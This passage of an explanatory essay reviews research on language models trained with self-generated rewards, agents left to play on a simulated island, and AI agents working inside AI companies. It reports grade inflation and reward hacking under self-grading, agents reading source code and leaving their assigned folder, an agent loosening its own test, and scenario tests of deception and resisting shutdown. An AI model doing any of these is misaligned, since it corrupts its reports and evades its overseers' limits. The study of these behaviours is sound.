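The effect both helped and harmed in one of their examples, which asked for the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by x² − 1. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B found the right remainder, −13x + 3, but kept checking it and reconsidering the format until it ran out of space. After 40 steps with a related confidence reward, it gave the right answer and stopped. After 80 steps, it set up the calculation correctly but added 5, 7, −12, −8 and −5 to get −5 instead of −13, and submitted the result without checking it.

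The effect also depends on the test. With the same related reward, the larger Qwen3-4B rose from 59.1% to 78.8% on MATH500 in 80 steps, but fell from 50.0% to 30.8% on the harder AIME 2025 competition. The competition set is small, so that drop amounts to only a few problems.

He and colleagues looked for settings that would prevent the decline. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems with each of five internal rewards, varying the randomness of the answers, the size of each update batch, the penalty for diverging from the original model and the number of answers per problem. At first, majority voting matched or beat training with an answer key. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Training eventually degraded under nearly every setting, and combining the most stable choices only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

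The rewards failed in different ways. One multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. If every token has a probability of 99%, an answer of 100 tokens scores 0.37 and one of ten tokens scores 0.90, so the model learned to write very little. Two others average the model's uncertainty over the whole text, and the model lowered that average by repeating predictable phrases. Self-certainty and majority voting failed most slowly.

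How long a model lasts before collapsing depends a good deal on what it knew beforehand. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 steps of majority-vote training and Qwen2.5-1.5B within 200. A version of Qwen already trained on the reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, did not collapse during the run. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with an answer key. He and colleagues therefore suggest a short majority-vote run, continued until the model collapses, as a test of which model is worth training. They say the test needs no answer key, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards are accurate, and their definition of accuracy requires the true answers.

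The model did not collapse in 600 steps when trained on 128 problems or fewer, but it consistently did with 512 or more. Training on the 40 questions of one competition improved the model's results on that competition and on another. He and colleagues suggest that with so few problems, the model learns particular answers without changing its general way of working. Internal feedback may therefore suit a model that has to adapt briefly to one set of questions, but it is much less suited to an autonomous learner, which is supposed to keep improving for as long as it runs.

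### Whether the collapse can be prevented

Zhao and colleagues had already seen accuracy collapse in one version of Intuitor, in which a fixed copy of the original model did the scoring. After about 100 steps, the model in training began adding a second problem, already solved, to the end of its answer. It could easily write this extra text with confidence, so its score rose while its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the model scored itself, with the scorer changing as the model trained, and they concluded that a changing scorer prevents such exploitation.

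Later experiments show that this conclusion was too strong. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), training Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor raised its average self-certainty from 55.0 to 61.5 between steps 30 and 80, while its accuracy on held-out problems fell from 73.4% to zero. The scorer changed along with the model throughout, but this did not stop the model from becoming certain of wrong answers.

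*Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent the collapse by combining two rewards. It rewards each answer for self-certainty and for the share of other answers that agree with it, and rescales the two rewards so that neither dominates. Each reward is meant to prevent the failure that the other causes when used alone. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, training on self-certainty alone shortened the average answer from about 990 tokens to about 100 in 60 steps. Training on agreement alone led to long answers that nearly all ended in the same result, and accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71.8% to zero between steps 120 and 140.

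The combination lasted longer, but accuracy still fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260. Joarder and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the 2% of tokens that most increase the model's certainty. With the penalty, the model kept 88.9% of its best score on school mathematics at step 340, compared with 97.7% when trained with an answer key. Three other models kept 95% to 100% of their best scores over runs of 200 to 340 steps.

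This is an improvement, but it does not refute He and colleagues. The new runs ended after about 43,000 problems, counting repeats (340 steps of 126 problems each), while the most stable run in the earlier study collapsed after roughly 68,000. The new penalty also limits how far a token's probability can move in one update, but not how far it can drift over many. Joarder and colleagues claim only that their method resists collapse, and they ran each experiment once. The paper's current subtitle describes the method as "collapse-resistant", but Lu and colleagues cite an earlier subtitle that described it as "collapse-free".

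Lu and colleagues accept fewer judgements instead of adding a second kind. Average certainty across an answer can hide a few very uncertain steps among a lot of easy text, so their method sorts each answer's tokens from most to least certain and compares two answers at ten points along that ranking. To beat another answer, an answer must be more certain at eight or more of those points. To earn a reward, it must beat three-quarters of the other answers to the same problem. If every answer to a problem earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem. The method excludes very short answers from the comparison, so it cannot reward the kind of brevity that other models collapsed into.

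Between the middle and end of training, accuracy on the training problems fell by about 4 percentage points with this method and by 44 with Intuitor. Two of the three models trained with this method also finished with higher averages over 12 mathematics and science tests than the same models trained with an answer key (39.2% against 36.1%, and 45.3% against 43.8%). However, the 4-point drop suggests that the method slows the decline but doesn't stop it. All three models were also small (at most 3 billion parameters).

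Both remedies thus delay the collapse, perhaps for long enough to be useful, since a developer can stop training while the model is still good. The developer needs a test with known answers to know when to stop, because the reward keeps rising even as the model gets worse.

Another option is to keep an outside check and use the model's confidence only as a supplement. In *Know When to Explore* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a checker marks every final answer. The model earns a small extra reward for being unsure on problems it fails more than 40% of the time, which encourages it to try something new. On easier problems, it earns extra for being sure. This raised scores on two competition tests by 1.3 and 2.9 points over training with the checker alone. The outside check determines when confidence deserves a reward, which purely internal methods cannot do.

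A language model can sometimes be trained on its own judgement of its answers, which works better as a reward when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. He et al. tested this with a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, for instance 3, 5 and 9 to make 24. Finding 3 × 5 + 9 may take several attempts, but checking it is quick. The model judged its own solutions, and its judgements served as the reward. Around step 200 the judgements became less accurate, because training favoured wrong solutions that the model had accepted. Their accuracy then recovered, while the number of correct solutions kept rising. One model that already followed instructions well went from solving just over 60% of the puzzles to more than 80%.

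### When the model writes its own grade

Intuitor calculates confidence from the model's probabilities. A more direct method is to ask the model to grade its own output and use the grade as the reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) show why an ideal reward maximiser would then always give itself full marks, and test whether real models learn to do so.

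Their argument needs three conditions.

1. The agent can influence the measurement that determines its reward.
2. It keeps that influence from round to round.
3. Manipulating the measurement pays more than honest work.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and a full grade always pays 1, while honest work pays at most r<sub>task</sub>, which is below 1. An agent that inflates its grade in every round collects 1/(1 − γ) in total, where γ is the discount factor. No policy can earn more. An agent that works honestly for one round gets at most r<sub>task</sub> in that round and at most γ/(1 − γ) afterwards. The difference is

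$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0$$

If honest work earns a reward of 0.2 and γ is 0.9, inflating every time gives a total discounted reward of 10, while one honest round followed by inflation gives 9.2. The honest round lowers the total by 0.8 whatever γ is, so a more patient agent would still inflate. The result resembles a simple delusion box, with the grade in place of a false picture. It describes the best policy for an agent whose only goal is reward, but doesn't establish whether ordinary training would find that policy.

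Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds under one of three arrangements. In the control, the model only did the task and was rewarded according to an outside score. In the "honest" arrangement, it also graded itself, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the "selfgrade" arrangement, its grade was the reward.

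On summaries, Llama's reward under selfgrade quickly rose to about 0.95, while the outside score of its work stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control arrangement. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average outside score. Inflation on summaries was about 0.92 when grades set the reward and 0.55 when they did not. The model graded itself with the same prompt in both arrangements, so the difference comes from tying the grade to the reward.

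The outside score for summaries was ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote. A good summary in different words can score badly, so 0.20 does not mean that one summary in five was good. A fair judge might well have given many of these summaries more than 0.20, so some of the 0.55 may be a mismatch between two scales rather than overconfidence. The mismatch affects the comparison between the arrangements much less, since both used ROUGE.

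However, the comparison mixes two changes, higher grades and worse summaries. If summaries in the honest arrangement also scored about 0.20, the average grade there was about 0.75. On that assumption, higher grades account for a little over half of the extra inflation under selfgrade, and worse summaries for the rest. The decline in quality is unsurprising, because selfgrade did not reward the summary itself.

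Africa and Ting found much less inflation on film reviews, about 0.20, and suggest that models inflate their grades more when a task is ambiguous. This is hard to establish with their measure, because a model that always gives itself full marks shows inflation equal to the gap between its actual score and full marks. Its inflation will therefore be largest on the tasks it performs worst on, whether or not they are ambiguous. A model can also inflate its grades and still be competent, as Mistral did when it scored about 0.75 on arithmetic.

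Results from two models of this size on three short tasks are not enough to establish how a frontier model would behave, and a number at the end of an answer is about the easiest measurement to manipulate. But the mechanism requires neither intelligence nor a wish for reward. Training reinforced the grade along with the answer, so whenever the model happened to grade itself generously, it became more likely to do so again.

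The obvious precaution against inflated grades is to record the grades a model gives itself without rewarding it for them. In these experiments, this removed the inflation on arithmetic and film reviews and reduced it on summaries. Africa and Ting warn that it may not be enough for a model that understands its situation, because high grades could still affect whether people trust or deploy it. Their experiment did not test this.

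### Models that set their own exercises

The methods described so far take their problems from people. In a proposer–solver system, one model invents problems and another solves them, or a single model plays both roles. Inventing problems resembles the way an autotelic agent chooses its own goals, and the designer has to decide what makes a problem worth setting.

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a single model play both roles with small programming exercises, such as predicting what a program returns. The proposer earns nothing for an exercise that the solver always gets right or always gets wrong. Otherwise it earns one minus the solver's success rate:

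| Solver's success rate | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 25% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 |

The proposer therefore gets the most reward for exercises that are hard but possible. As the solver improves, old exercises bring less reward and the proposer has to find harder ones, so the system builds its own curriculum without any problems written by people.

The solver's reward comes from outside the model, which is why He and colleagues count it as external. A computer runs each proposed program to get the right answer, then checks the solver's attempt against it. The checker doesn't become more lenient as the model becomes more confident, so the feedback loop that entrenched "100%" in the pricing example cannot start. However, the system can practise only what a computer can check.

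R-Zero, another system of 2025, has no such checker. According to He and colleagues, it trains the solver by majority vote and rewards the proposer most when the solver's confidence is about 50%. A hard problem with a definite answer can split the solver's votes in this way, but so can a badly worded question with no answer. The proposer could therefore be rewarded for questions that merely confuse the solver, much as a robot rewarded for prediction error can be rewarded for watching a noisy television.

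Running the code rules out exercises without an answer, but it does not show whether an exercise teaches anything. Suppose a program scrambles a long number so thoroughly that the solver can only guess the last digit. The solver will be right about 10% of the time however long it practises, and under the formula the proposer would receive a reward of about 0.9 every time. The formula rewards current difficulty, even if practice does not reduce it. CPMobius, a 2026 system that He and colleagues also describe, rewards the proposer for changes in the solver's performance, which is much closer to rewarding learning progress.

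These systems are good evidence that a model can choose useful practice for itself within a field such as programming. They are weaker evidence that a model can choose what to do in general, because people selected the field, the kinds of exercise and the formula for the proposer's reward.

One result worried Zhao and his colleagues, who called it an "uh-oh moment". While they were training Llama-3.1-8B in this way, its written reasoning on one exercise included the aim of outsmarting both intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. The model could only set and solve programming exercises during training, and a single passage cannot show that setting its own exercises was the cause. Llama had already learned from a vast amount of human writing, including many stories about scheming machines. The code checker examined only programs and answers, so it could not have discouraged the passage.

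## Observations of language-model agents left without a task

Models that set their own exercises still work in a field that people have chosen for them, such as programming. A few researchers have left language models running without a field, exercises or a reward to see what they would do. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at MIT that left thirteen agents alone for thirty hours, each on its own copy of a simulated island.

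### How the island worked

Each agent, called Eko, was the language model Claude Opus 4.7 running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Claude Code normally edits software, but here it controlled a body through six text commands: move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. It received lists of the objects on the island, with their positions, sizes and colours, but no pictures.

The island had twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and flat-topped hills of various heights, the tallest of which was a pillar called the Spire. It had no scoring system, but the researchers built in one hidden mechanism. If the rock hit something with enough force, up to eight small cubes appeared.

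The island and the agent's session reset every hour, and only the agent's folder of files survived. One file was a diary, and another held notes on what the agent had learned about the world. At the start of the next hour, the agent received the notes in full and a one-line summary of each diary entry. The model's weights never changed, so the agent could carry what it learned from one hour to the next only through these files.

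Each hour began with the message "Begin". Whenever the agent stopped, a program replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do."

### What the agents did

Eight of the thirteen agents reached the top of the Spire, between hours 2 and 30. The Spire is too tall to jump onto from the hill beside it, so they stacked cubes against it or used the rock as a step. Four agents built towers of at least ten cubes. Agent 9 spelled out its name in cubes, rolled the rock at ten "pins" and used the ring as a basketball hoop. Infobae's *Una IA construyó templos y rituales propios tras pasar 30 horas sola* (2026) describes another agent that built a stone circle like Stonehenge, then a tower that fell. The agent arranged three of the fallen blocks and called the result "Hubris".

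The agents all started with the same files on the same island but became quite different from one another. Agent 12 never climbed anything. Each hour for 25 hours in a row, it checked its notes for a shape it had not yet made, then laid it out on the ground. Its figures included an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat. Some agents also spent time doing nothing and answered each request to continue with a full stop.

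Cloos and colleagues argue that much of this fits the criteria scholars have used to recognise play in people and animals. The agents made up rules they did not need, as when agent 1 tried to hop around a ring of eight cubes without touching the ground. They also repeated activities with variations, pretended that objects were something else, and pursued goals that served no further purpose.

Agent 10 also checked one of its own records. It had logged a juggling "marathon" of fifty cycles, then noticed that the cycles had been too short for the cube to leave its hands and come back. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. When Africa and Ting rewarded models for the grades they gave themselves, the models inflated those grades. Agent 10 gained nothing from its record, so this one honest check doesn't show what the same model would do if its score mattered.

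### What the agents learned

After the thirty hours, the researchers gave each agent four tasks, with an hour on a fresh island for each task. They gave the same tasks to thirteen new agents that were identical except for their blank memory files.

| Task | Agents with 30 hours of experience | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the most was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the most was 6 |
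| Get objects onto the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar heights overall, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | Every agent built higher than 4 blocks |

The experienced agents did much better at the first three tasks and no better at the fourth. Cloos and colleagues suggest that an agent can learn to build a tall tower during the test hour. Two new agents must also have discovered in that hour that the rock makes cubes, because they built more than two five-block towers and twelve cubes are enough for only two.

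The comparison shows that free time on the island was useful, but not that the freedom made it useful, because no third group spent thirty hours practising assigned tasks. An agent told to spend the time finding out how the island worked might have learned as much or more.

To find out how the experience helped, the researchers chose three agents, deleted every mention of one technique or belief from each agent's notes, and ran the edited and unedited versions five times on each task.

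Agent 2 had written down that throwing the rock hard produces cubes. Without that note, the average number of five-block towers it built fell from six to two, the most that the original twelve cubes allow. Its results on the other three tasks did not change.

Over thirty hours of experience, Agent 7 became worse at stacking blocks, a task a beginner could do, because of a mistake in its notes. According to its notes, the command for placing a block could not stack blocks reliably, so the agent should throw them into position. After the researchers deleted this claim, the agent built significantly taller towers.

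Agent 12 had a more damaging false belief, which the researchers left in place. Its notes listed as "verified" the claim that a jump raised it only about two centimetres, and included advice against trying to climb. The other twelve agents had recorded that they could get onto a platform by jumping and then moving. Agent 12 never got onto one during its thirty hours or in the tests.

Agent 12 was like a robot that never goes back to a locked door. Occasionally choosing a goal at random might have corrected its mistake, but the Eko agents had no rule requiring them to do so.

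### A throw that the designers had not planned

To land a block on the Spire from the ground, an agent has to throw it higher than 20 units, and even the fastest vertical throw from a standing position falls short. Six agents discovered that the block goes far higher if they throw it mid-jump, and seven had the technique in their notes. Cloos and colleagues did not know that their simulator allowed this.

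Agent 9 ran something close to a controlled experiment. It threw a block straight up at the same low speed from the ground and while rising in a jump. The throw from the ground peaked at 8.77 units and the throw from the jump at 25.62. The agent concluded that the block was inheriting the agent's velocity. If so, a throw made while falling should peak lower than one from the ground. The agent tried this, and the block reached 8.07 units.

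When the researchers deleted the throwing technique from agent 1's notes, the time the agent needed to get a block onto the Spire rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. But when the task was to get many objects onto the Spire, agent 1 did better without the note, probably because it went back to placing objects, which is slower but more reliable than throwing them.

According to a footnote in the paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote the code for the island and added the inherited velocity without being asked to. The agents had therefore found an undocumented feature of another model's software. This was still a real discovery, since they had no access to the code and worked out the rule from its effects.

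An agent that looks for undocumented features may go beyond useful ones. In early runs, before the researchers isolated the agents from the rest of the computer, some agents read the island's source code. Some came across other runs in progress and began interacting with them. Others worked out from the names of nearby folders that they were part of an experiment and wrote notes about what it might be testing.

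Cloos and colleagues give no figures for how often this happened. The prompt for the final runs tells the agent to work only inside its own folder, and if the early prompt did too, these agents were violating that instruction. Either way, they had no task that gave them a reason to look around the computer. This is the study's most important evidence about danger. A designer who leaves an agent free to explore has to decide in advance what it can reach, because the agent will not identify the intended limits itself. The researchers reach a similar conclusion and recommend extra monitoring and containment for agents at play.

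### How much came from the instructions

The project page, *Is this Machine Playing?*, states that the agent "had a curious disposition and no goal". The disposition came from a file called SOUL.md, which described the agent as naturally curious, easily bored and in love with exploring. The system prompt, the text that set up each session, instructed the agent to adopt this persona. A sceptic could fairly say that the agent acted curious because the researchers told it to.

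The researchers tested this by running five more agents without the file and with a much shorter system prompt. As far as they could tell, these agents took up about as wide a range of activities as the first thirteen. So the description of a curious character was not necessary for the variety, although a modest effect could easily go unnoticed in five runs.

However, the agent still had other instructions, including those in its memory-file template to mark each claim as verified or as a hypothesis and to note what evidence would confirm or refute it. Norelli told Infobae that Eko has quite a scientific attitude. Some of that attitude matches the instructions in the template, which the five extra agents also received.

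They also kept the message telling agents to continue, and the hourly restart. Cloos and colleagues introduced the restart because agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into loops of idling. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of working through a very long session, and expect better models to overcome it. For now, thirty hours of activity consists of thirty separate one-hour sessions, each started from outside.

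The model seems to matter more than the persona. The researchers ran five agents on GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex and five on Kimi K2.6 in Moonshot AI's Kimi Code, all with the full prompt and SOUL.md. Both groups did far fewer kinds of things than the Claude agents. Only one of the Codex agents reported building a tower, none of the Kimi agents reported laying a pattern on the ground, and only one of the ten reported reaching the Spire. The Codex agents spent more of their time resting or tidying their files.

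These agents played less than Claude did, which suggests that the words in SOUL.md aren't enough to produce play. The comparison can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the software around it, because each model ran in its own programming assistant with a different default system prompt.

### A language model as the judge of play

The researchers also compared three Claude models over their first ten hours on the island. Opus 4.7 accumulated a play score roughly five times that of Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three, with Sonnet 4.5 in between. Another model, Claude Opus 5, rated each episode of play from 0 to 100 on the four criteria.

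A judge's preference for its own model family can't easily explain this ranking, since all three candidates were Claude models and the researchers had removed the models' names from the transcripts. The researchers also told the judge to count only actions that changed something on the island, so an agent could not earn points just by calling its behaviour a game.

The totals, however, are sums over all of an agent's episodes. Ten episodes rated 60 add up to 600, while a single episode can add at most 100. A model that played five times as often as another may therefore score five times as high, even if its play was no richer.

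For the comparison with Codex and Kimi, Claude Opus 4.7 read the agents' notes and sorted their activities into a fixed list, which the researchers had drawn up from recordings of Eko agents. If those were mostly Claude agents, the list will be better at capturing Claude's usual activities. The method also misses anything an agent did but didn't write down, and Codex agents wrote less. A separate analysis of the full transcripts still found Codex agents less active on the island, so the difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

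It would help to have people rate the recordings without knowing which model they were watching, because in an earlier study of agents without tasks, models from different companies had stable but conflicting biases when assessing such behaviour in themselves and each other.

### Eighteen runs without an island

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) studied agents that had no body and no world to explore. They could store and search their own memories and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly and did not normally start a conversation. An agent's final response in one cycle became a private note to itself in the next. Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles a run.

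The agents' prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want". It also described them as designed for continuous exploration and said they had to choose for themselves what to explore. As on the island, nobody named an activity, but the prompt suggested that the agents should do something.

Szeider sorted the eighteen runs into three patterns. In some, the agent gave itself a project and carried it out. In others, it ran experiments on its own thinking. In the rest, it wrote philosophy about its own nature.

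| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Three of the six models each followed a single pattern in all three of their runs. The chance of this would be only about 3% if the model made no difference and each run fell into a pattern at random, with the overall frequencies in the table. Szeider's settings made the models' output fairly predictable, which could have made a model's three runs resemble one another. But Grok ran on the most predictable setting and still produced all three patterns.

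In one o3 run, for example, the agent decided to study how ant colonies find their way, and came up with the idea of a "negative pheromone" that would warn other ants off a path. It turned this into an algorithm, analysed a small version mathematically and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it imagined the run, predicted success and found four bugs in its own code. The agent had nothing outside itself to check the prediction against.

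In one of the Gemini runs, the agent tried to predict its own behaviour. It forecast that it would begin the next cycle by sending the operator a message about predictability, but it began by rereading its notes about itself. The agent called this an exciting discovery. For its next experiment, it predicted only that its first action would be some kind of internal reflection, which is much easier to get right. This agent made its test more lenient after a failure, whereas Agent 10 on the island made its juggling rules stricter. Both could change their criteria because an agent that sets its own goals also decides what counts as reaching them.

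The operator may have influenced some of these runs. When the same Gemini agent asked what it was for, the operator replied that the aim was to see what would emerge, and the agent then spent several cycles on emergence. The models that wrote most about themselves also tended to message the operator most. Claude Sonnet 4 sent about eight messages per run, while o3 sent fewer than one.

What the agents did probably also depended on what they had to work with. Szeider's agents had only a memory, an operator and a prompt about their odd way of existing, and unsurprisingly many of them wrote about that. The Claude agents on the island had blocks and hills, and spent their time on those. The versions of Claude were different, so this comparison is only suggestive. But it fits the early island runs, in which agents began writing about the experiment after finding evidence of it.

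### Choosing goals without an intrinsic reward

No program in either study computed an intrinsic reward. An Eko agent got no score for finding a new hill, and no training update made it more likely to look for another. The agents still thought of goals, practised them and judged the results, which is most of what an autotelic agent does.

Earlier systems built language models into that loop more explicitly. Cloos and colleagues describe *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) as the closest to theirs in design. Its agent, like Eko, keeps its memory in files, but it has no body, and its designers included a separate stage in which it must propose its own tasks. Eko's model came up with tasks without such a stage, which suggests that the designers of a capable agent may not need to include one.

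This is strong evidence against the claim that an agent needs a reward for curiosity, computed as it runs, to choose what to do. The tendency to set goals must have come from the model's training and the text it received. Training looks like the larger influence on what the agents did, since changing the model changed their behaviour much more than removing the persona did. Cloos and colleagues argue that the agents were not merely replaying examples from training, because they learned techniques that worked only on this island. That is true of the techniques, but the choice of bowling, basketball and Stonehenge looks very much like something the model learned from people, since human writing contains a great deal about what people do with free time and a pile of blocks.

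The agents in the island study, like the models that played *ARC-AGI-3*, could have been rewarded for exploring during training. The study shows only that they did not need such a reward during the thirty hours.

A novelty bonus also keeps an agent active, whereas the Eko agents tended to idle after a few hours until a timer and an automatic message got them going again. They could choose their own activities, but they relied partly on their designers to keep them working.

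### What the behaviour says about motives and experience

Agent 12 spent 25 hours drawing. It may have had a lasting interest in drawing, or it may simply have continued the list of its earlier drawings that it read at the start of each hour. The researchers could use their method to test this by deleting the drawings from agent 12's notes to see if it took up something else, or by giving its notes to another agent to see if that one started drawing. The edits they report removed techniques and beliefs about the island, not records of what an agent liked to do.

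For the same reason, it is hard to say whether the agents had the lasting preferences that Luck and d'Inverno require for autonomy. In the main runs, the agent received a file every hour that included a preference for novelty. The five agents without the file are better candidates for having preferences of their own, but their wide range of activities doesn't show whether a preference caused it, or which one.

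Thirty hours of play do not show that an agent would put its own goals ahead of someone else's. In the Czech Television (ČT24) report *AI krabi prozkoumávali svůj virtuální svět. Chovali se jako zvídavé děti*, Cloos says that agents such as Claude Code can play if people let them, and can also follow instructions exactly. The four tests support him to some extent, since the experienced agents took up the assigned tasks. But each task came at the start of a fresh hour, and no instruction interrupted an agent in the middle of something it had chosen, apart from the regular reminder to update its notes. Interrupting an agent with a task would be a better test of whether self-chosen goals compete with obedience.

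Cloos also told ČT24 that the effect on later performance is causal evidence that Eko's play shares some basic mechanisms with human and animal play. This goes too far, because the edits show only that written notes caused the improvement. They would probably have shown the same if the agent had taken the notes during a compulsory lesson.

The agents' remarks about feelings are even weaker evidence. Near the end of one hour, agent 1 decided to walk through scattered blocks before the reset removed them, and wrote that it wanted to "feel it now". A model trained on human writing can produce such a sentence whether or not it feels anything, and this one had read in SOUL.md that it was "becoming someone". Cloos and colleagues define play by behaviour and leave open whether the agents enjoy it. Szeider thinks the patterns he found probably reflect the models' training data and design, not genuine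 self-awareness.

Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was struck by the island agents' behaviour but wanted more evidence about the processes behind it. According to Infobae, she told MIT Technology Review that the paper did not contain enough information to confirm what the models were really doing. That evidence would have to come from inside the model, for instance by measuring its internal activity while it plays and while it writes a story about someone playing.

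## Evidence from staged scenarios, deployed agents and incidents

The island agents chose their own activities but did no work for anyone. AI companies run many more agents on tasks that people assign, including the development of new AI models. The companies' records show how much an agent can do without choosing its own purpose. Staged tests and one serious incident show what can go wrong even when someone else sets the task.

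### What agents do inside AI companies

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

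OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Code was the largest category in January. By August the agents were also giving much more technical help and monitoring more training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

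Anthropic published its own figures eleven days after OpenAI. It rates work on a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL3 the AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of it was at AL5.

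On van Lier and colleagues' ladder, this is the level at which a system generates its own sub-goals. An agent that has to find out why a training run is slow may decide to write a measuring tool first, but the goal of a faster run came from someone else. Moving from AL3 to AL4 makes the agent more independent without giving it more say in the purpose of the work. At AL5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system would also identify the problem and determine what work it required. Its final goal, to make better models, could still come from the company.

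Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that, in a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

Both companies used AI to measure their own systems. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how people and AI carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether its agents had succeeded, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain.

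Language models tend to be lenient judges, so 26% may overstate the level of automation. Leniency is less likely to explain the rise since February if Anthropic rated both months in the same way. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automating research and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the report's case. METR's complaints included the small sample and the framing of a survey about how people used the models. The new index avoids some of those problems by relying on work records, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its key metrics.

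Even if these figures are heavily overstated, they count against the claim that an agent needs an intrinsic reward to do long and difficult work. Neither company describes giving its agents a curiosity bonus while they work, though a reward for exploring could have been part of their training. The work people have kept for themselves is more interesting evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled humans at running a well-specified experiment, but still has large gaps in its judgement when choosing goals.

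A reward for novelty or learning progress would not obviously close that gap, so the gap is not clear evidence that autonomy requires intrinsic motivation. A research leader has to judge which results matter to other people, and plenty of novel experiments don't. A long record of which projects turned out to be useful might teach this judgment better than curiosity would. The share of planning that agents do can't settle whether autonomy requires intrinsic motivation either, because people keep those decisions partly by choice.

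Anthropic's monitoring figures are weaker evidence of danger than their size suggests. About 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August. A monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out. That month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 actions. A second monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. Some of the blocked actions may have been harmless, and the count leaves out any harmful actions the monitor missed, so these figures don't give a rate of harmful behaviour, let alone of harmful goals.

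### Scenarios that supply a temptation

To study harmful goals directly, researchers put agents in fictional workplaces and give them a reason to misbehave. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models in 1,396 such scenarios for "intrinsic value misalignment", in which a properly working agent acts unethically without having been given a malicious instruction.

Each scenario starts from one of five motives: avoiding oversight, seeking power, saving effort, resisting shutdown or restrictions, and resolving a conflict between goals. A language model then writes the agent's role, a problem to solve, a safe solution, a risky one, and a "source of risky action", which is a fact that might lead the agent to choose the risky option. In one example, an AI called Lyra summarises patient records for an overwhelmed hospital while doctors wait. Lyra has a tool that uploads files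 to an outside service, and the risky action is to send confidential records there for faster processing.

On average, the agents took the risky action in 20.9% of scenarios, ranging from 10.7% for Claude 4.5 to 25.6% for Qwen3 1.7B, a small model. The rate varied much more by kind of harm than by model. Agents disclosed sensitive data in 41.5% of the scenarios designed to test for it and used deception in 37.0%, but used blackmail in only 0.3%.

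Scenarios about saving effort produced risky actions 26.0% of the time, and those about resisting shutdown 15.8%. The designers labelled each scenario with a motive, so these rates do not measure laziness or self-preservation. The model that judged each run received the label and the risky action to look for, and decided whether the agent had taken that action. Lyra could upload the records simply to help the doctors, with no aim of its own.

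Chen and colleagues also read 20 of the runs that ended badly. In 16 of them, the agent recognised the competing values but put a value such as efficiency or convenience ahead of safety. That is a serious fault in an agent with access to hospital records, but it looks more like a bad ranking of priorities than a hidden drive.

Varying the randomness of GPT-4.1's output hardly changed its rate of risky actions, which stayed between 18.5% and 20.5%. The researchers infer that the behaviour comes from basic properties of the model. This shows that the tendency is stable but not that it is a motive, because a settled habit of putting speed first would be just as stable.

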